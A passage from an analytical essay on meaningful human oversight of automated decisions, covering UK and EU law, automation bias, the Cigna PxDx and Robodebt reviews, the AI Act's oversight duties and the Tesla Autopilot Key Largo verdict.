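The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in reaching it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it allowed the Secretary of State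 to make regulations, subject to a parliamentary vote, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A future minister could therefore make the test much stricter or weaker.

The Act also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may automate the decision if it tells people about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

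A company whose reviewers have stopped reading may thus break the law without realising it. The law allows it to automate the decision, but it has probably not provided the required safeguards, because it believes that its employees are deciding. A rejected applicant who does obtain human intervention gains little if whoever re-examines her case is just as complacent.

The ICO is consulting on how to interpret the new test, and its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the regulator expects "active and genuine" involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change the outcome. A complacent reviewer fails the requirement to be active.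 LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) also asks for timely and competent review. It points out that many decisions outside Article 22 require human review too, so an organisation that passes the test may still owe people a proper check.

Organisations seem to fall well short of this in practice. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations on the Use of Automated Decision-Making* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

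The same section of the Act uses a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence officer who approves every output unread has had that opportunity, so the decisions are not entirely automated. This test follows the power view, though the one a few paragraphs above it seems to require engagement. Parliament evidently thought it could choose between the two, which is a difficulty for the claim that human decision-making always implies attention. But the contrast also suggests that "meaningful involvement" has to mean more than an opportunity, or Parliament would have had no reason to word the two tests differently.

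### What a supervisor needs to be effective

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, in contrast to a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because a careful reviewer who checks a hundred correct outputs improves none of them, even though her involvement is more than symbolic. The definition works better when applied to the whole process, which should produce better decisions over time than the machine would alone.

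The EDPS is closer to this view on deference. It reasons that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it therefore wants deployers to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to build in effective oversight accordingly. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it would not bind a court.

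The EDPS draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the woman who approved outputs for six months.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | Her position when the output is wrong |
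|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real means of changing the system or its effects | She has it, since rejecting the output would stop it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know how to avert it | She lacks it, because she has not read the page |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and carry it out | Unclear; it depends on whether she could have kept her attention on the work |
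| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | Doubtful, if she now mainly wants to clear the queue |

A complacent supervisor most clearly fails the condition of epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as having sufficient knowledge. They regard automation bias as a threat to this condition because people turn their attention elsewhere when a system works well. A supervisor who has not read a warning on her screen has access to it in the ordinary sense, but she does not know what it says.

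Self-control is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. They conclude that such oversight would be ineffective because she cannot keep her attention on it. If our supervisor is likewise unable to pay attention, her complacency has taken away her self-control as well. If she could have read the page with a little effort, she still had self-control and did not use it. Sterz and colleagues say that "learned carelessness", the habit people form when nothing goes wrong for some time, could similarly be a problem of self-control or of intentions that no longer suit the job.

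Intentions can also fail because of what an employer rewards. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. The EDPS recounts that many of the employees responsible for checking the notices processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. In theory, they had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but management had given them a different aim.

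### Cigna's doctors

American patients have brought a similar complaint against Cigna, a large health insurer. Cigna used a program called PxDx (procedure to diagnosis) to check whether the treatment on a bill matched a diagnosis for which Cigna would cover it. If it did not, a company doctor signed off the denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

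Policyholders sued in a federal court in California that July. State rules require insurers to carry out a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of a claim, and the plaintiffs said that was impossible in 1.2 seconds. They also cited their health plans, which said a medical director would determine whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna has described PxDx as a simple tool that speeds up payment for routine procedures, and has pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care because of it.

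In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed parts of the case but let claims under federal benefits law proceed. He reasoned that if the plaintiffs' account was right, Cigna could not reasonably interpret a promise that a medical director would decide as permission to let the program decide in substance. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so nobody has yet established how long any doctor looked at any claim. The doctors undoubtedly had the power to refuse to sign, but for the judge that did not settle whether they had made the decision.

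A California law in force since January 2025 specifies more of what a decision involves. Only a physician or other qualified professional may deny a request on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

According to the plaintiffs, however, Cigna set up a process that let its doctors sign denials in batches without opening the files. This differs from complacency in the usual sense, where a reviewer gradually loses interest in files they once read. In Robodebt and, on the court's view of the evidence, in Uber's reviews, the organisation also failed to provide for real assessment. Our supervisor had the time and information to assess each output. Treating her approvals the same way extends the reasoning of these cases from organisations that made review impossible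 or pointless to a person who stopped doing it.

### One careless approval or a settled practice

If attention is necessary for control, a single lapse seems to matter. A reviewer who reads 999 loan applications properly but approves the machine's refusal of the thousandth while distracted has not assessed that application. Article 22 protects people from individual decisions, and the British test concerns involvement in "the decision", so the thousandth applicant has a good argument that the decision on her application was solely automated, however carefully the reviewer read the others.

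The European guidance suggests a more lenient view of brief lapses, because its example is someone who *routinely* applies profiles without influencing the result. It would also be odd to say that a well-run bank had switched to automated decision-making because a reviewer lost concentration for half a minute. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on the context, and a brief lapse need not bring a supervisor below that level.

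Separating the remedy from the penalty can reconcile the two answers. An applicant who can show that nobody assessed her case should get a proper assessment, even if the lapse was unusual. A regulator deciding whether to fine the bank should ask whether such lapses were a regular practice that the bank knew about or should have discovered. The law does not explicitly draw this distinction, but drawing it would give the applicant the assessment she was owed without penalising the bank for every lapse of attention.

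A related worry is that the view requires supervisors to read everything, which may not be a good use of their time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system was prone to, or to focus on borderline grades.

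The view can allow this kind of selection. If a university decides that its examiners will read only borderline papers, the examiners control those grades and have some control over the rule for choosing the papers. But nobody has assessed the remaining papers, so the university should not tell those students that an examiner assessed their work. This arrangement may be acceptable for low-risk decisions, but it is less so where the law entitles everyone to a human decision.

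### What an affected person can find out

A rejected applicant can rarely tell how closely the reviewer looked at the application. The rejection letter probably carries an official's name, and it would read the same whether the official spent an hour on the case or a second. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision, but an organisation that believes a human was involved will not think it has to provide this. The applicant may therefore have to show that the decision was automated before she can get the information she needs to show it.

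A right that depends on a reviewer's attention has a serious practical weakness, because the people it is meant to protect usually cannot find out how much attention their case received. Cigna's policyholders learned of the 1.2-second average review time from journalists who had obtained internal records. The right will protect very few people unless someone other than the person affected has to produce the evidence.

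The Amsterdam court put the burden of proof on Uber. The European guidance supports this approach by telling organisations to record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of their processing. The presumption of automation that the EDPS favours would have a similar effect if lawmakers adopted it. A company that could not show real review would have to treat its decisions as automated. Short review times can be part of the evidence, though companies may then learn to produce longer ones. Placing the burden of proof on the organisation cannot reveal what a reviewer was thinking, but it means that the organisation, which can monitor its reviewers, loses when the evidence is unclear.

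### Whether she is excused

Denying that the supervisor had control could give her an unwelcome excuse. People commonly think that we are responsible only for what we control, so if she lost control when she stopped reading, she might claim that the error was no more her fault than a stranger's.

This difficulty is especially clear in the framework of Sterz and colleagues, who argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If complacency deprives her of epistemic access, she is not morally responsible for a wrong output she approves. She would be responsible but ineffective only if complacency affected her intentions and nothing else.

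Her defence covers the moment of approval but not necessarily the weeks before it. The power view's argument from an earlier choice can also be used here. If she noticed that she was skimming and could still have concentrated, she met all three conditions with respect to her own checking. She can then be responsible for giving up control, even if she no longer had it when the error arrived. As before, this argument does not apply to a supervisor whose attention drifted without her noticing.

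The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues offers little further support for excusing the complacent supervisor. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash. The supervisor did have a meaningful choice, and she was ignorant because she did not use it.

The difficulty is smaller in law, because a court can still find the supervisor negligent for breaching a duty to exercise control. Sterz and colleagues warn, however, that their account of responsibility is not a blueprint for legal rules, which vary widely.

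Data-protection law also shows that a court can decide whether a human was really involved without blaming that human. Its duties fall mainly on the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. When the Amsterdam court found that Uber's review was little more than symbolic, Uber faced the consequences, not the reviewers. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to recognise how much a particular arrangement allows the human to do, partly to prevent scapegoating. The engagement view makes scapegoating easier to prevent than the power view does, because under it a company cannot point to an inattentive employee as proof that a human was in control.

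### Six months of approvals

On this view, our supervisor did not control the wrong output, because she had stopped assessing what she approved and the system's decision took effect as if she had not been there. Nor did she control the correct outputs that she approved without assessing them. If the outputs were loan decisions, every applicant in those last weeks received an automated decision, and the lender may owe them safeguards that it never offered. She can still be negligent, for the reasons just given, but the lender cannot defend the decisions by saying that she made them.

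This view explains what happened to the applicants more convincingly than the power view does, because they were promised a human judgement and did not get one. It is less convincing as an account of control in general, because the legal test for automated decisions is whether a person was meaningfully involved, and someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The British provision for the intelligence services shows that lawmakers sometimes settle for an opportunity to intervene. But where a rule is meant to ensure that somebody assesses each case, a supervisor who assesses nothing does not satisfy it.

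On this view, the supervisor has a duty to form her own opinion before approving anything. She should look at both the output and the evidence behind it, and be able to say why she agreed. If she has not read a case, she should leave it unapproved, even if the queue grows.

The deployer has to organise the work so that she can do this, by setting a workload that leaves time for assessment and avoiding targets that reward speed alone. It should also keep evidence of how its reviewers reach decisions. If it no longer has that evidence, or the evidence shows that they have stopped reviewing, it should treat the decisions as automated and not describe them as human. It should then tell the people affected and reopen cases where they may have suffered harm.

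The provider can make engagement easier or harder. Sterz and colleagues discuss systems that withhold their recommendation until the supervisor has reached her own conclusion, which should keep the recommendation from influencing her. People seem to like such systems less, and a deployer that bought the software to save time may like them less still. But a supervisor who has to decide first cannot simply approve the machine's answer, and she has a reason to look again when it differs from hers.

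## The view that control belongs to the whole arrangement of people, machine and organisation

On the third view, control belongs to the whole arrangement the supervisor works in, rather than to the supervisor herself as on the power and engagement views. The arrangement includes the machine, the screen that shows its outputs, her hours and workload, the managers who set them, and any other checks on the result. In a hospital, for example, a pharmacist might check each prescription and a nurse might check it again at the bedside. If a daydreaming pharmacist misses a wrong dose but the nurse catches it, then on this view the hospital has kept control of its medicines. If both miss it because the rota gave them twice the work they could do, the hospital had already lost control when it drew up that rota.

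### Complacency as a known property of the job

The main argument for this view is that complacency is foreseeable. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are prone to it too. An engineer leaves gaps in a steel bridge because the deck will expand in summer. If she left none and the deck buckled, nobody would accept hot weather as an excuse. Similarly, a company that assigns one person to approve thousands of nearly perfect outputs knows, or could easily find out, that her attention will probably lapse, and it can plan for that.

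Unlike steel, people can notice what is happening to them and try to resist it. Supporters of the view can accept this, because their argument is about what a planner may rely on. The company decides how many outputs the supervisor sees in an hour, how long she works without a break, whether a second person checks a sample, and whether anyone looks at her approval times. She usually decides none of these things. If control consisted only of her powers or her attention, the people who made those decisions could say they had never controlled the outputs, even though they influenced the error rate more than she did.

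This view also accounts for short lapses in attention better than the engagement view does. Everyone's mind wanders, so an arrangement that works only if one person never loses concentration is badly controlled from the start. If the arrangement catches the errors a distracted supervisor misses, it stays under control during her lapse.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known philosophical version of this view in 2018. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces their version to a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if she acts through a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons for and against it, and the mechanism is her own. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp fails the first condition because no reason, however strong, would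 have stopped him.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these ideas into two conditions for meaningful human control of a machine. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. By "system" they mean the people and procedures as well as the machine.

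The test for tracking is whether the result would have been different if there had been a good reason for it to be. In the welfare example, the program recommends stopping a family's payments. If it relied on last year's income and the family has since lost its only wage, that loss is a strong reason to keep paying. The arrangement tracks this reason if the program, an official or an appeals clerk would respond to it before the payments stop. Tracking requires only that the final result depend on the case, whoever or whatever makes the difference, while the engagement view requires the supervisor's own answer to depend on it.

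A complacent supervisor therefore weakens tracking but does not necessarily destroy it. Suppose an attentive supervisor catches 90 of every 100 errors and a complacent one catches 20, so that 10 errors get through in the first case and 80 in the second. If the company adds an independent check that catches 80% of the remaining errors, those figures fall to 2 and 16. The arrangement is now much safer, and it catches more errors with a complacent supervisor than with none. But her complacency still multiplies the errors that get through by eight. The figures would be worse if she and the second checker each relaxed because the other was there.

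Tracing depends on what people know. The supervisor has had proper training, so she understands the machine and knows that she is answerable for her approvals, but she may not understand how six months of correct outputs will affect her checking. If her manager understands this and accepts responsibility for dealing with it, the arrangement can satisfy tracing through him. But each person may know only a part. The provider's engineers may know which errors the software makes but have never seen the office where people use it, while the manager knows the office but assumes the software is always right. Then nobody understands how the machine and the supervisor behave together, and tracing fails even though everyone is conscientious.

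Meaningful control requires both tracking and tracing. If a manager knows that his reviewers have stopped reading and does nothing about it, the arrangement satisfies tracing because he is clearly answerable, but it no longer tracks the reasons against a wrong output.

The theory leaves open whose reasons are relevant. The Robodebt reviewers, for example, served their managers' targets well by processing notices without proper review. Tracking would be worthless as a legal test if it counted only the aims of those in charge, so a court would have to include reasons that the law recognises, such as whether the person owes the money. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as a philosophy of control more than a theory that can be applied directly, and think it has to be translated into tasks and roles for engineers and policymakers.

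### How the AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act attempts something like this translation for high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and many systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Commission has estimated that they make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market.

Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on an output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with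 the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

The Act thus requires two organisations to make human oversight possible. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They ask whether the Act's division of duties fits what psychologists know about the causes of automation bias, and find that the provider controls only some of those causes.

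| Cause of automation bias | Who can do most about it | What the Act expressly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and presentation of information | Provider | Design for effective oversight; enable awareness of automation bias |
| Instructions for use | Provider | The same |
| Overseers' training | Deployer | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Workload and working environment | Deployer | Give overseers the "necessary support" |
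| Tiredness and conscientiousness | The overseer, and the deployer through shifts and selection | Nothing specific |

Article 26 does not mention automation bias, although the bias occurs on the deployer's premises and the deployer controls many of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14, which does mention the bias. They reason that if legislators thought the bias important enough to name, deployers should also have to make overseers aware of it, as far as they control its causes. They present this as a plausible interpretation, and a deployer could reply that legislators would have written the duty into Article 26 if they had wanted deployers to have it.

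Even a duty on both organisations would require them only to enable awareness, and an overseer can be aware of automation bias without checking any more carefully. A supervisor may be able to define the bias in a training quiz and then approve the next 40 outputs unread, because knowing about the bias does not make the work less tedious. A deployer could instead halve her workload, which might help her to concentrate without teaching her anything about bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for unnecessarily limiting the remedy to measures that raise awareness.

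They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. A provider could easily add a sentence to the manual and say that it had enabled awareness, whether or not anyone read it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never finds out whether its warnings work cannot know that it has met that standard. On their reading, the Act requires measures that make the bias less likely.

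Regulators would have trouble enforcing this. One wrong approval seldom shows that the overseer was biased, since she may have considered the case and made an honest mistake. Investigators would need a series of decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect them to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the time stamps of approvals for signs of inattention. Investigators must also know what the right decision was. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a provider tells users that its recruitment software is fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who accepts the list may have deferred to the machine, or she may have judged that a difference of one candidate among twenty is too small to prove unfairness.

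A rule aimed only at over-reliance could also encourage under-reliance. To be safe, a provider might design its interface to make overseers reject more outputs. The deployer would bear the consequences of the extra errors, and people might be denied loans or school places they should have received.

A gap in the Act's coverage is more serious for the arrangement view. Some systems in the listed areas escape the high-risk category if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may still over-rely on such a system, and that no supervisory authority reviews the provider's judgement beforehand. A system can therefore avoid the duties meant to keep human review effective because its provider assumes that the review will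 work.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest making the duties more precise by having the technical standards that support the Act refer to current research on automation bias. The standards were still being drafted when the two wrote in early 2025. A standard could contain a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified, or it could require providers to test how real overseers behave. A test would give better evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost of testing on every high-risk system. A deployer could take all these steps and still make "solely automated" decisions under the GDPR, because the *SCHUFA* test is how heavily the final decision depends on the machine's output.

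### A driver with 23 strikeouts

Driver assistance is a harder test for the view because the supervisor usually has no employer. She decides when and for how long to drive, and how tired she is willing to be at the wheel. The manufacturer is the only other party with much influence over whether she watches the road.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was calling an airline to book a flight when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her companion, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

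The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts the two sides agreed on before trial. Autopilot would have kept the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and never braked. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert, which didn't help McGee because his head was below the dashboard. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up.

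Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was intended only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. A driver who ignored the car's audible warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, reset the system and carried on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

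McGee's testimony shows that awareness of responsibility may do little to stop a driver relying on the car. He testified that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to spot a stop sign and react to it, but that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. He could have passed a test on his legal responsibilities and still have thought, as he reached for the phone, that the car would probably deal with whatever was ahead.

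The car and the company both had evidence that this supervisor was not supervising, but neither responded in a way that changed his behaviour. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the arrangement did not track a very good reason for taking Autopilot away from him.

### The recall and the duty to watch the driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot and reached a similar conclusion about the design in general. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention, while its ease of use and its command of the car encouraged drivers to trust it. In crashes across all versions of Tesla's hardware, drivers had taken evasive action late or not at all. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" was misleading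 because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update that strengthened warnings and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, thought the update would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash by keeping McGee from using Autopilot that day. The recall did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road Tesla had designed it for. NHTSA later opened a second investigation to assess whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes in updated cars. That number alone is not enough to judge whether the update worked, because it doesn't account for how far the cars had driven or how often they had crashed before the update.

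UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises them. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged and to escalate its warnings if she is not. This goes further than the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias, because the car has to respond when the driver stops paying attention, whatever she knows about the bias. The United States does not apply the UN's vehicle regulations.

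### What the Florida jury decided

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing among other things that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads and it did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this argument in June 2025 because an injury can have several legal causes. She held that the plaintiffs had produced enough evidence for a jury to consider, including evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. Her ruling allowed the claim to go to trial but did not establish that complacency had caused the crash.

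Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn drivers that not watching the road is dangerous, because every licensed driver knows this. The judge asked instead whether it was equally obvious that a driver should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, given that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly claimed that cars driving on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Reasonable people could disagree about that, so it was a matter for the jury.

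The evidence on complacency had weaknesses. People crash at that junction without Autopilot, and drivers of ordinary cars drop their phones too. Cummings believed that McGee had expected the car to make up for his inattention, but she conceded that nobody could know whether he would have used his phone in a car without Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. They awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant. Most of the $243 million was punitive, and Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that jurors also heard about Tesla's past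 crashes, its exaggerated claims for Autopilot and suggestions that it had deleted data. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much they blamed the lack of driver monitoring.

It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been drivers, and Marquette Law School notes that in most American states a driver found 67 per cent responsible would have collected no damages. Tesla would have owed nothing in such a case, even with the same design and the same share of the fault. Manufacturers therefore have less financial reason to prevent complacency when it mainly endangers their own customers.

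Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding every other. The victims had argued that the car needed a driver-facing camera, software limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. According to the brief, none of these was standard in 2019, and the extra braking could have caused rear-end collisions if the car reacted to nonexistent hazards. Florida law judges a product by the technical knowledge of its time, and the Chamber fears that manufacturers will otherwise become insurers of reckless customers.

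A duty to design for inattention does need a limit of this kind, since no design can protect people from every careless driver. But the danger was already known in 2019. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and develop better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond, though it maintains that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations. The car was also already counting McGee's strikeouts, so Tesla would not have needed new technology to keep him off Autopilot for longer after his tenth or twentieth.

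The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The victims replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot was defective and had misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

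Even if the verdict survives, it only partly supports the arrangement view. The two sides agreed that the driver of a partly automated car controls it and is responsible for what happens, and the jury still found Tesla liable. A court can therefore hold a manufacturer liable for encouraging complacency without deciding that anyone but the driver had control. But it can do so only after somebody has been hurt and has sued. A legal requirement of control that covered the whole arrangement would let a regulator act when the strikeouts began to accumulate.

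### Whether anyone is left in control

Critics can object that control shared among so many people belongs to none of them. The supervisor can blame her workload, the manager can blame the software, and the provider can blame the way the manager used it. Each excuse may be partly true. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which an organisation causes a harm but no individual contributed enough to seem responsible. Under the power view, an injured person at least knows whom to accuse.

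Tracing is meant to prevent this, because an arrangement in which nobody understands the system and accepts responsibility for it does not count as under human control. A company could not defend itself by showing that responsibility was too scattered to assign, since that would be admitting it had failed the test. Several people can also owe the same duty in full. If two lifeguards are both supposed to watch a pool, neither can excuse himself by saying he had to watch only half of it. The Florida jury divided the blame between McGee and Tesla, but either of them could have prevented the crash.

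This answers the objection in theory. In practice, the law still has to specify who must understand the whole arrangement, and the AI Act does not do so clearly. The provider knows the interface and the deployer knows the workload, but Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that it is unclear how to tell a breach of the provider's duty from a breach of the deployer's. If an overseer misses an error because a badly designed screen made an excessive workload worse, each organisation can argue that the fault falls under the article that governs the other.

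Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring the deployer to name one senior manager who must find out how the machine and its supervisors perform together. The deployer is the natural choice because only it can observe both. The provider would have to tell that manager whatever he needs to know about the system's errors. But without a budget or the power to suspend the system, he may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. He satisfies the tracing condition in a useful sense only if he can change what he is answerable for.

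### Judging the six months by the arrangement

The woman who approved outputs for six months worked in an arrangement that, as far as we know, nobody had designed with complacency in mind. The company gave her enough time, information and authority, which would satisfy the power view. But it relied on her staying attentive for half a year and had no other way to stop a wrong output from taking effect. Human control was lost at some point during those months, before the wrong output revealed the loss, because she had stopped reading and nobody had noticed or replaced the check she was supposed to provide.

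The answer would be different if the company had re-examined a sample of her approvals every week, seen her checking decline and moved her to other work for a while. One error might still have gone undetected between samples, but the arrangement would have been under control because the company had responded when she stopped paying attention.

She is less at fault on this view than on the power view, but she still bears some fault. McGee knew or should have known he was inattentive, because his car had given him 23 strikeouts, whereas she received no such signal. If she noticed the problem herself and kept quiet, she shares the blame for what followed, because she withheld something that the people running the arrangement needed to know.

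The first requirement is that the deployer plan the work on the assumption that the supervisor's attention will decline. It should decide in advance how to detect the decline and how to respond, whether by rotating people, reducing the number of outputs to review or adding a second check. It should also give a named person the authority to suspend the system when supervision is no longer working. Warning the supervisor about complacency is worthwhile but does not replace any of these measures.

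The provider should test its system with people who have used it long enough to become bored, because a one-afternoon trial would miss complacency. It should tell the deployer how often the system is wrong and what its errors look like. Where possible, it should use the software, and not only the manual, to restrict the system to the conditions it was built for. If the system records signs that a supervisor has stopped paying attention, those records should reach someone who can act on them, or should trigger a restriction that the supervisor cannot cancel by restarting the machine.

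The supervisor has to do the checks that the arrangement assigns to her and report when she can no longer do them properly. Her employer must make it safe for her to say so. If she would lose her job for admitting that she has been skimming, she will probably keep quiet, and the company will lose its earliest warning.

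## The view that the law should stop counting human vigilance as a safeguard

Under the arrangement view, a company can count its supervisor as one protection among several, as long as it plans for her lapses. Under the fourth and most sceptical position, the company gets no credit for her vigilance. This position holds that a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to use should assume that nobody will notice a wrong output unless something draws attention to it. If the system would be too dangerous on that assumption, the company must improve it, add protections that work without an attentive person, or not use it.

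Under this view, people could still decide difficult cases, answer alarms and hear appeals, since each of these tasks gives them a reason to pay attention. Supporters object only to allowing a dangerous machine on the grounds that somebody is watching it for rare errors.

### How a weak safeguard does harm

Suppose a fire inspector lets a theatre open without sprinklers because an usher has promised to watch for smoke. After a hundred uneventful performances, the usher stops looking. The audience is now less safe than if he had never made the promise, because without it the inspector would have insisted on sprinklers.

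Ben Green (not the human-factors specialist who wrote about the Tempe crash) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that governments have repeatedly made this kind of mistake. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that the great majority of the research suggests they cannot.

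Some of this research concerns automation bias and complacency, but much of it concerns people who were paying attention and judged badly. American judges, for example, have often overridden software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased the number of people detained. An employer who kept supervisors alert would therefore still have to show that the supervisors' corrections helped.

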